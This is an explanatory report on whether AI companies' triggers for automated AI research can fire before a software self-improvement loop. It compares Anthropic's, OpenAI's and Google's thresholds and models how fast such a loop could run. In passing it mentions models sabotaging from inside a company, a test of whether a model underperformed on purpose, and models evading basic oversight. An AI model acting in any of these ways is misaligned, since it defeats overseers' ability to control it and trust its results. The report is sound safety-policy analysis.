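# Can triggers on automated AI research fire before a self-improvement feedback loop?

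## What is a trigger on automated AI research, and what does it have to beat?

A trigger on automated AI research is a commitment by an AI company to take specified measures once AI speeds up or takes over the research that produces new AI models. The measures range from stronger security to a halt in development. They are meant to take effect before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI and progress becomes much faster than ever before. Companies began publishing such commitments in 2023, when AI did little of their research. In 2026, founders and chief scientists of leading laboratories signed a joint statement, which Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reprinted in a newsletter. It says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict.

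### If-then commitments

These promises are examples of what Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, calls if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the company must have protections Y in place, and it will delay releasing or developing the model if it needs the time. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company may release it only if users reliably fail to get the dangerous advice out of it, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. People who expect the capability next year and people who never expect it can agree on the same commitment, because the doubters expect it to require little of them beyond some testing.

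A commitment's threshold is the level of capability or acceleration it specifies. Its safeguards are the protections: security, monitoring, limits on use, and checks on alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended). The trigger fires when the company formally determines that AI has reached the threshold.

Anthropic (2023), the maker of the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind and has revised it many times since. By December 2025 there were twelve. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, and eight contain conditions for halting development. The three most common dangers in them are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Six companies cover automated AI research in some form: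 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. The policies were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

Companies run evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, to find out whether it is near a threshold. The most informative test is usually impractical. Evaluators can't ask novices to build a real weapon with a model's help, so they set an easier task, such as answering biology questions, and infer that a model that fails it would fail the harder one too. Once a model passes, evaluators learn little about whether it could do the harder task. Results also depend on the evaluators' effort, since a model that looks incapable may do much better with a different prompt, further training or more tools. Karnofsky explains that, for both reasons, some policies leave a buffer by requiring action when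 a capability seems near, before it is clearly present.

Evaluators can test a model on pieces of an AI researcher's work, but many of the tasks that matter most take months and a lot of computing power. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it was increasingly hard to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed its research threshold of the time, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

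### Why research on AI gets a trigger of its own

A faster way to train language models isn't directly dangerous in the way a bioweapon is, so the case for a trigger on automated AI research needs more steps. Karnofsky (2024) set out those steps in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. The top research teams at the leading companies probably had no more than a few hundred people each at the time. AI able to do their work at similar cost could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands of researchers. Research at that scale could bring every other danger forward, including weapons advice, hacking and risks nobody has listed yet, leaving less time to prepare for each. Training methods would also change quickly, which makes it more likely that a model develops harmful goals without anyone noticing. A lead of a few months over rivals, which today means a slightly better product,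 could come to mean vastly more capable AI.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly argues that automated research could amplify the other risks it lists, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, calls the most extreme of these outcomes speculative and highly debatable, but the case for a trigger rests only partly on them. AI companies have strong reasons to make their models good at AI research, and the work gives quick feedback and needs little physical presence, so models may well become good at it before they become good at robotics or weapons science. A threshold on AI research would then be a useful early sign even if no feedback loop followed.

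### The software-only feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965. A machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, divide the loop into types by what the AI improves: software, chip design or chip production. Software here covers algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and every other source of progress except hardware.

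In the software-only version, AI systems do research and find, for example, a more efficient training method. The company uses it on the chips it already owns to get a more capable model, or more copies of an equally good one. Those models then do the next round of research. Davidson and colleagues expect this loop to start before the other two, because the work is entirely virtual and the companies can generate the data they need to automate it. It also has the shortest delays. Training a leading model takes about three months and improvements made after training take much less, while building a new chip factory takes years.

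The loop is also hard to see from outside. Rivals can roughly observe how many chips a company has, so as long as progress depends on buying more chips, no company can get far ahead in secret. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) points out that this would no longer hold if software progressed very fast.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson used a toy example. One AI worker writes three research papers in three months, and the results double the efficiency of the software, so two workers can now run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two workers finish in two months, and progress speeds up even though ideas have become harder to find. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows down.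 At six papers, twice the original number, they again need three months, and the pace stays the same. Real research has other constraints, above all the computing power that experiments use, and growth models are meant to account for them. According to Davidson, even a loop that dies away could first produce a burst of progress ten times faster than usual.

### The loop is already turning, weakly

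AI starts helping to make better AI as soon as researchers find it useful, which happened some time ago. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that the true effect in March was somewhat below fourfold.

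A loop in this weak sense is already running, so no trigger can fire before it. "Before the loop" has to mean either before the acceleration sustains itself, with each improvement arriving sooner than the last without added hardware, or before progress becomes too fast for people to respond to. Either can happen without the other. A burst of progress might be too fast for any safety team in the industry even if it later dies away, and a self-sustaining loop might start slowly enough to leave years to prepare. Speed matters more for a trigger, because people need time to build the safeguards.

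The threshold for "too fast" is a judgement. In what he describes as a rough research note, Davidson puts the dangerous pace of software progress at three times that of 2020–23. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halved every twelve months before, it would halve every four months at that pace, an eightfold gain in a year. He compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year with no increase in training compute, but starting from AI that is already extremely capable.

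### Pace of progress and researcher uplift

Anthropic's eightfold and fourfold figures bear on researcher uplift, which is how much more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. They don't show that AI is improving eight or four times as fast. The pace of progress, which is how fast AI capabilities improve as a multiple of an earlier rate, rises by much less than researcher uplift.

Part of the reason is Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job saves at most the time that part took. If an engineer spends half the day writing code and AI reduces that time to zero, output at most doubles, because the rest of the work still takes as long as before. Anthropic has run into this limit with code review, where people have become the bottleneck. Even how lines of code translate into researcher uplift is disputed. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has published a model of this relationship,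 but some METR colleagues disagree with it.

The step from uplift to pace is larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in two stages. Capabilities grow through better software and through more computing power for training. Suppose each has been adding one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing power still adds one, software has to add three, so it must advance three times as fast. Cotra's own range is two to three times. Software research, in turn, needs experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, in the simple economic model that Cotra uses (a Cobb-Douglas function), output rises with the square root of labour, and a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times the labour:

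(2 to 3)² = 4 to 9

That is what it takes to double the pace at the start. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping the pace doubled takes more uplift, perhaps tenfold after some months. Cotra calls this number very uncertain, but it fits informal reports from Anthropic staff. They put their uplift at about twelvefold in a year when, by METR's measurements, capabilities at the company advanced about twice as fast as in the year before.

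This difference can decide whether a trigger has fired. A February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy set the research threshold at compressing two years of progress into one, and readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. If it meant productivity, the March poll, taken at face value, would have put the company past the threshold already. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress.

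### Four dates and a test

Whether a trigger works comes down to the order of four dates:

1. AI reaches the threshold in fact.
2. The company determines that AI has reached it, and the trigger fires.
3. The safeguards come into force.
4. Progress becomes too fast for people to respond to.

Anthropic's case suggests that the first two should be treated separately. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that the company's models of July 15, 2026 had already crossed its early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, in an amendment to its share prospectus that Zinner quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). If METR's suspicion is right, close to four months passed between the crossing and the announcement.

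The warning time runs from the day AI reaches the threshold to the day progress becomes too fast. Into it the company has to fit the delay in recognising the threshold and the time it then needs to prepare:

delay in recognition + time to prepare < warning time

Suppose the warning time is eight months, and a company needs four months to recognise that AI has reached the threshold and six more to put its safeguards in place. The trigger fires in month four, so the commitment has worked on paper, but the safeguards arrive in month ten, two months too late.

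Faster recognition would give this company enough time only if it took less than two months. The company could also start preparing before the trigger fires, or set a lower threshold, which would give it more warning but would sometimes make it act on premature alarms. Davidson's proposal uses a lower threshold. In it, danger begins at three times the old pace of software progress, and companies should pause at twice the old pace unless the safeguards are ready.

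Davidson's main warning sign is three years' worth of software progress in eighteen months. The long window reduces the risk of mistaking a lucky run for a trend, but if the pace jumps to exactly double and stays there, the sign takes the full eighteen months to appear. If AI is very likely the cause, he would accept one year's worth of progress in six months. Neither sign helps much if the pace goes from double to triple almost immediately, so he adds an evaluation as a backup. For example, a model might attempt ten research tasks on its own, chosen so that a model unable to complete five of them could not plausibly triple the pace.

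If the company in the invented case pauses development in month four, its own progress no longer moves it towards the fourth date, and it has its six months to prepare. A company that keeps developing while it prepares has to pass the test in full. A pause by one company doesn't stop its rivals, though. Anthropic has argued that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who is in front. Anthropic has also said that it would expect to slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did the same.

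## What must happen before each company's trigger fires?

How much warning a trigger can give depends on its threshold. Some thresholds describe what a model can do, such as the work of a research engineer. These are leading indicators, because a company can test for the ability before the model has helped to build a better one. Other thresholds describe the pace of progress. An observed speed-up is a lagging indicator, because the better models already exist by the time anyone can measure it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use both kinds of threshold. The speed-up has to be twofold at Anthropic and fivefold at OpenAI, while Google gives no number.

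### Anthropic's two levels of 2025

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains both levels. A model reaches AI R&D-4 when it can do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely.

AI R&D-5 is a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling means growth in effective compute, a measure that treats better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. If a new training method gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute has doubled. Anthropic estimated its growth between early 2018 and early 2024 by multiplying three yearly factors, for computing power, more efficient algorithms and improvements made after training:

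4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two years of growth at that rate, 35-fold a year, would multiply effective compute by 35² = 1,225, which Anthropic rounds to about 1,000. AI would reach the level if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew about 1,000-fold in a single year, or if Anthropic projected that it would. The calculation is rough because the factor of 3 is an informal estimate. Anthropic would also have had to guess the model's effective compute whenever the most capable model belonged to a rival.

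If computing power kept growing 4.2-fold a year, software would have to improve about 290-fold to make up the rest, up from 8.4-fold before. Because these gains multiply, we compare their logarithms, which show software advancing about 2.7 times as fast as before.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic would act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was unlikely to reach it. The policy also set an earlier checkpoint, which was the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If a model could not do these tasks, Anthropic considered both research levels ruled out. Once a model could do them, the company had to start testing for the levels themselves.

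On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but in the same note it admitted how hard the threshold had become to rule out. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy and removed AI R&D-4. It moved the risk behind that level, a model with misaligned goals working inside the company, to a separate threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage. But Anthropic no longer had a lower level tied to the automation of research.

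### From "two years in one" to a doubled pace

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept only the idea behind AI R&D-5 and dropped the effective-compute calculation. A model would reach the threshold when Anthropic judged that it could achieve in one year what had taken two at the 2018 to 2024 pace of progress. Anthropic now had to conclude that a model had reached the threshold, whereas before it was enough that the company couldn't rule this out. Anthropic explained that it couldn't yet specify in much detail which evaluations would settle the question.

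Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 2 April 2026, clarified that the threshold concerned the pace of progress and added a second way to reach it, through models that could replace the company's research staff. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, kept both routes and tightened the one based on pace. It was still the latest version when Cotra discussed it in November.

The staff route applies if Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company defines as no more than five times what the people cost. This is a leading indicator, but probably a late one, because the pace of progress could double while the company still needed people for a tenth of the work. By Amdahl's law, if AI did the other nine tenths in no time and people did their tenth as slowly as before, output could rise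 as much as tenfold. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace takes a four- to ninefold rise, at least at first.

For the route based on pace, Anthropic has to find that all of the following hold:

1. It observes or expects progress in aggregate capabilities at double the baseline rate. There are two baselines, and progress has to be double both: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
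2. It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Anthropic gives an example of a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that pace means an 81-fold gain (9²) in one year. If computing power grows 27-fold while algorithms improve threefold as usual, the extra progress comes from hardware and the trigger does not fire. If instead algorithms improve 27-fold and computing power grows threefold, AI may well be the reason, although a larger research staff could also explain it. Anthropic needs only a plausible case that AI was the cause, so the trigger fires more easily than it would if proof were required.

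In the second version of the example, software is advancing at three times its old pace, because 27 is 3³. Davidson also puts the danger at a threefold speedup, though from a somewhat different baseline. If Anthropic waited until it could observe the doubling, and software had produced all of the extra progress, its trigger would therefore fire at roughly the speed Davidson already considers too fast.

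The word "expects" lets Anthropic act on forecasts about models it has not yet trained, so the trigger can fire before the progress it measures has happened. Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it declared the threshold met on the basis of expected progress, in the filing that Zinner quotes. But the policy has no rule for how far ahead the company should look or how confident it has to be, so two careful people could read the same internal data and disagree by months about when the threshold is met.

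### What the July revision changed

Version 3.1 had only the first of the two baselines, the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without AI. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to half its earlier pace because good ideas had become harder to find, and AI restores the earlier pace. AI has then doubled the rate expected without it, which satisfies the condition on pace in version 3.1. The condition in version 3.4 is not satisfied, because progress is no faster than it used to be. AI would have to quadruple the slowed pace before the version 3.4 trigger could fire.

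Anthropic made this change on purpose. It explains in its changelog that the threshold should not apply when the pace is constant or slowing, even if it would be dramatically lower without AI. If AI has only been offsetting a slowdown, one could argue that it will continue to do so, and Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. It adds that this has been difficult to put into workable terms. In the same revision, it tightened the third condition from requiring that the trend *could* lead to greater acceleration (version 3.1) to requiring that this seem likely (version 3.4).

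The argument holds as long as AI's contribution and the slowdown keep cancelling out, but nothing ensures that they will. The slowdown could level off while AI's contribution keeps growing. Progress would then speed up when research already depended heavily on AI, and none of the company's triggers would have fired before that. Still, the new baseline has an advantage, because past progress is at least on record, whereas nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI.

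Anthropic made all these revisions within five months, and the research threshold became harder to reach in at least two ways. Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 in February, and from July the pace had to beat a second baseline. Since February the policy has included a remark that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but Anthropic had not added one by version 3.4.

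### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical, and the lower one, High, is an early trigger of this kind. A model reaches High when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

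This is a statement about researcher uplift, and it corresponds to a small change in the pace of progress. Suppose the assistant doubles what each researcher gets done. With the square-root rule that Cotra uses, software progress speeds up by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. If software and computing power had each contributed half of all progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, the overall pace becomes

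(1.4 + 1) / 2 = 1.2

times the old one. OpenAI chose the level with this in mind. It regards High as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and as the point by which it needs to have made significant progress on the security and safety research that Critical will demand.

OpenAI considers a model Critical if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is that a generational improvement, such as the step from the model o1 to its successor o3, takes a fifth as long as equivalent progress did in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024.

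"Several months" could mean many things. If it means six, the lagging indicator takes this much progress to establish:

6 months × 5 = 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace

At four weeks each, six or seven steps as large as the one from o1 to o3 would fit into six months, all before the indicator is met. Those six months would bring 30 months of progress at the old pace, and three months would bring 15. These figures leave out the period when the pace is rising, which matters because the pace is unlikely to jump to five times the old one overnight. If it rose evenly over the preceding half-year, it would average three times the old pace and add another 18 months of progress, bringing the six-month figure to 48. By comparison, six months at Anthropic's doubled pace would bring 12 months of progress.

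A fivefold pace would also take far more than five times the research labour. On the same assumptions as before, software would have to advance nine times as fast, since (9 + 1) / 2 = 5. Under the square-root rule, that takes 9² = 81 times the research labour, compared with nine times for a doubled pace. These numbers are only illustrative, but the gap between the two thresholds is so large that better estimates would be unlikely to close it.

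OpenAI has a Critical level because new capabilities and risks could appear faster than its current oversight practices can identify and deal with them. That point is very close to the last of the four dates, when progress becomes too fast for people to respond to. The lagging indicator would show that this date had passed only several months afterward, so any advance warning has to come from the High level or the leading indicator.

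### Is OpenAI's red line too late?

A May 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, makes much the same calculation. It reads "several" as six months, assumes that the pace jumps to five times the baseline and stays there, and arrives at roughly three years of progress. Six months at that pace is actually two and a half years of progress, but the essay also predicts that the pace will quickly rise to ten or twenty times the baseline, which would make its estimate too low.

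The essay spends much less time on the leading indicator. It argues that an agent better than the best human researchers comes too late to act on, so "we can basically ignore it". This goes too far, because OpenAI's trigger needs only one of the two indicators, and an agent has to exist before it can speed up research. Suppose OpenAI builds a superhuman research scientist in January, and by April the agent has raised the pace of research to five times that of 2024. On the six-month reading, the lagging indicator is met in October. The leading indicator could fire in January, or as soon afterwards as OpenAI had tested the agent, with most of the year's acceleration ahead. If it failed to fire, the company would make thirty months of progress at the 2024 pace between April and October, before the lagging indicator was met.

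The leading indicator could well fail, though. Research might speed up fivefold without any single agent being superhuman. The AI researchers in Karnofsky's argument, for example, only match human ones but far outnumber them. With such a workforce, OpenAI might find no individual agent better than its best scientists and have only the lagging indicator to rely on. More basically, OpenAI has not defined "superhuman research-scientist agent". The framework contains no benchmark or method for recognising one, as the essay points out, so OpenAI's leadership decides when the leading indicator fires.

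The essay makes the same criticism of the lagging indicator, since OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or explain how to compare one release with another. This is awkward because OpenAI lists measurability among its criteria for tracking a danger in this way. The company also describes the risk as one of "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities".

The essay argues that the measurements are poor, citing the research group Epoch's 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for algorithmic progress in the first stage of training. It concludes that a fivefold acceleration might already be within the uncertainty. Epoch's interval doesn't quite support this, because its upper end is only about three times its lower end, so a fivefold change would stand out. The worry may still be justified for progress made after the first stage of training, which is harder to measure.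 But a twofold change would be lost in Epoch's interval, so the objection applies more strongly to Anthropic's lower threshold, which the essay prefers. A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but requires detecting a smaller change.

The essay itself proposes a numerical leading indicator, under which OpenAI would halt when METR's time horizon passes two months. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Two months is roughly what a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, though the essay concedes that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. It estimated that this threshold left about two years to prepare, if the horizon kept doubling every three and a half months. An outside body could at least check such a threshold, which nobody can do with "superhuman". But evaluators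 would need many tasks that each take a skilled person two months, and the result would still measure only a model's abilities, so someone would have to infer the effect on the pace of research.

Another of the essay's objections is that OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a comparable system without them. This affects what happens after the trigger fires, not when it fires. A further objection is that OpenAI certifies itself. According to the essay, outside organisations helped to evaluate the model GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, and one tested whether it underperformed on purpose, but none evaluated it for self-improvement.

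### Where OpenAI's newest models stand

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, is a safety report on two models, Astra and Sol. OpenAI rates Astra High for self-improvement and Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Astra's High rating means that OpenAI's early trigger has fired, but its Critical trigger has not.

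Two months before, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI had announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. An intern is junior to the mid-career engineer in the definition of High, so the announcement is consistent with the rating. The job titles are only loosely comparable, since High describes the effect on all of OpenAI's researchers and an intern is a type of system. Anthropic's abandoned AI R&D-4 is perhaps the nearest equivalent to the intern. If it is, OpenAI has announced reaching a goal close to what Anthropic treated as a threshold until February.

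The headings of the OpenAI card suggest that the company has concentrated its Critical-level testing on biology and cybersecurity. They list evaluations that bear on the Critical level for those two areas, but for self-improvement they list evaluations for High, followed by "additional informational assessments". Without a definition of a superhuman research scientist, it is hard to see how a dedicated evaluation for Critical self-improvement would work.

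A Critical rating would not necessarily keep a model off the market. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI rated both Astra and Sol Critical for cybersecurity but still launched them.

### Google's acceleration and automation levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, has two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level when Google has used it in AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that researches how to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost as the human team.

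Google's acceleration level is a purely lagging indicator, because the speed-up must already have happened. It has no equivalent of Anthropic's "expects", and Google doesn't put a number on "substantially" or specify whose progress it means. The text would allow Google to fire this trigger when progress reached one and a half times its historical pace or to wait until the pace had tripled. The automation level resembles Anthropic's staff route but is stricter about cost. An AI team that cost four times as much as its human counterpart would count at Anthropic but probably not at Google.

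Instead of an early level, Google has alert thresholds, which are warning lines below the real level. Google places them so that a model should cross one before it could reach the real level unnoticed between two assessments. Test results, expert opinion or other information can show that a model has crossed an alert threshold. Google then assesses how close the model is to the real level and draws up a response plan. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds. It may also update an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the real level. This flexibility is useful when an alert turns out to be false, but it also means that crossing an alert threshold doesn't commit Google to much.

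Google has thought about evidence more carefully than its wording on acceleration suggests. For weapons or hacking, evaluators have to worry that outsiders will try harder than they did to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. Google doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use its own record of speeding up research as evidence, alongside formal evaluations. If researchers were getting far more done with a new model, Google could take this into account before the model had produced a successor, and an alert could come earlier than the acceleration level alone would allow.

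In the same revision, Google added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for less severe risks. The tracked level for machine-learning research covers a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight, not the speed of research. Google therefore has no formal early level for acceleration, and Anthropic has had none since February.

### The thresholds side by side

| Company | Condition | Leading or lagging | Latest public status |
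|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (until February 2026) | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Leading | Withdrawn; Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below it |
| Anthropic, staff route | Models can replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Leading | Not the basis of the November 2026 determination |
| Anthropic, pace route | Progress at twice the baseline rate, plausibly in large part because of AI | Lagging if observed, leading if expected | Declared met in November 2026, on expected progress |
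| OpenAI, High | Impact like a mid-career research engineer assisting every researcher | Leading | GPT-6.2 Astra reaches it, GPT-6.2 Sol does not |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Leading | OpenAI rates Astra High, one level lower |
| OpenAI, Critical | A generational improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Lagging | OpenAI rates Astra High, one level lower |
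| Google, acceleration | Use of a model has substantially accelerated AI progress | Lagging | The April 2026 framework rates no model |
| Google, automation | A model can do all the work of any AI research team at similar cost | Leading | The April 2026 framework rates no model |

The companies also differ in how sure they have to be that AI is the cause. Anthropic's trigger requires that AI be a plausible cause. OpenAI's lagging indicator requires a model that is "causing" the improvement, and Google's acceleration level requires progress that results from using one. If a company also adds staff and data centres in the same year, their effects will be hard to separate from AI's. Anthropic could fire its trigger before anyone had separated them, while OpenAI and Google would have grounds to wait.

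In every case the company decides for itself whether AI has reached the threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk reports that contain these judgements. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, which the leadership can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. Anthropic promises an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on a model that has crossed the research threshold. But the promise applies only after Anthropic has concluded that the model crossed it, so outsiders aren't guaranteed a say in that decision, which matters most for timing. Outsiders can get a say in other ways, as METR did with the August 2026 report, and a trust that helps oversee Anthropic can ask for a review at any time.

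The public might not learn that a trigger had fired. Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches one of its critical levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. If Google believed its safeguards had dealt with the risk, this provision would not require it to tell anyone.

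## How fast could a software-only loop run, and what could slow it?

Anthropic's trigger fires at twice the previous pace of progress, and OpenAI's lagging indicator at five times. How much time a company then has left depends on how fast the loop runs once AI does the research. Nobody has seen a fully automated AI laboratory, so estimates of its speed come from growth models that economists first built for the whole economy. The versions for AI hold computing hardware fixed, but companies would probably keep adding chips, which would make progress faster than these models predict.

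### The basic model

Let S be the level of AI software and E all the research effort that has ever gone into it. The model assumes that

S ∝ E^r

The exponent r measures the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software has doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. This includes improvements that make models more capable as well as those that let them run on less compute.

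After full automation, AI supplies the effort, and better software supplies more of it:

new effort per month ∝ S

For S to double, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But twice as much AI labour is now available. Compared with the previous doubling, each one therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. At r = 1 the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. In Davidson's example of the research papers, three papers for the first doubling and eight for the second correspond to an r of about 0.7.

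Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes one month:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 10 months | 53 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

With r = 0.7, progress slows from the start. The second doubling takes about 41 days, and the next three take 55, 74 and 100 days. Eth and Davidson work through this case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and point out that software would still improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. They think this very roughly matches the yearly gains that leading AI systems were making at the time from software and hardware together. So even a slowing loop could deliver about a year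 of ordinary progress without new chips, starting from AI that can already do all of its developers' research.

With r = 1.2 each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. Adding up an endless series of them gives

1 / (1 − 0.89) ≈ 9

so infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine months. That can't happen, which means that r has to fall at some point as software approaches physical limits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, give human population as a precedent. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and later doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. The growth has since slowed, and they expect any accelerating process to end in the same way.

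The value of r matters much more later than at first. After two doublings, about two months in, a loop with r = 0.7 is only two weeks behind one with r = 1.2. A company watching its own progress would struggle to tell which loop it was in.

### Where the estimates of r come from

Researchers can estimate r before full automation, because people have been putting effort into software for decades. They divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of the effort behind it. Eth and Davidson mostly draw on estimates by Epoch, which used the number of researchers in a field as its measure of effort in image recognition:

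| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson calculated the last figure themselves and advise treating it with great caution. They divided the median class of algorithms' 28% annual efficiency gain on large problems by the roughly 7% annual growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, which gives 4.

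Eth and Davidson put the most weight on image recognition, where the 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. This range covers only training efficiency. They raise the estimate to between 1 and 4 because better prompting and fine-tuning multiply the gains, and because new abilities are worth more than doing old tasks more efficiently. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the hardware would no longer be growing. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the software loop has about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself if nobody acts to slow it.

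In August 2025 Davidson and Houlden published a more detailed version of the same reasoning in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from image recognition and adjust the number five times:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, training efficiency | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable models | 2.8 |
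| Improvements made after training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to find algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Easy ideas used up by 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden's adjustments first nearly triple r and then cut it by more than two thirds, leaving it just above 1, the value that separates a loop that speeds up from one that slows down. Several of the adjustments are informed guesses, and a modest change to any of them could push r below 1. To allow for this, they use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress at least begins by accelerating.

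### How much progress in how little time?

The basic model assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice they duplicate each other's work and compete for the same computers. Davidson and Houlden allow for this, and with computing power held fixed their model becomes

growth rate of S ∝ L^(αλ) × S^(−β)

Here L is research labour, α is the weight of labour compared with experiments, λ is lower the more researchers get in each other's way, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. Since AI supplies the labour in proportion to S, the growth rate is proportional to

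S^(0.3 − 0.25) = S^0.05

and r is the ratio of the two numbers, 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2. The loop does accelerate, but barely. Ten doublings of software would raise the pace by a factor of only 2^0.5, or 1.4, even if r didn't fall in the meantime. With the same r of 1.2, the basic model has the pace more than tripling over ten doublings.

Three main parameters drive their results: r, the initial speed-up from full automation, and the distance to the limits of software.

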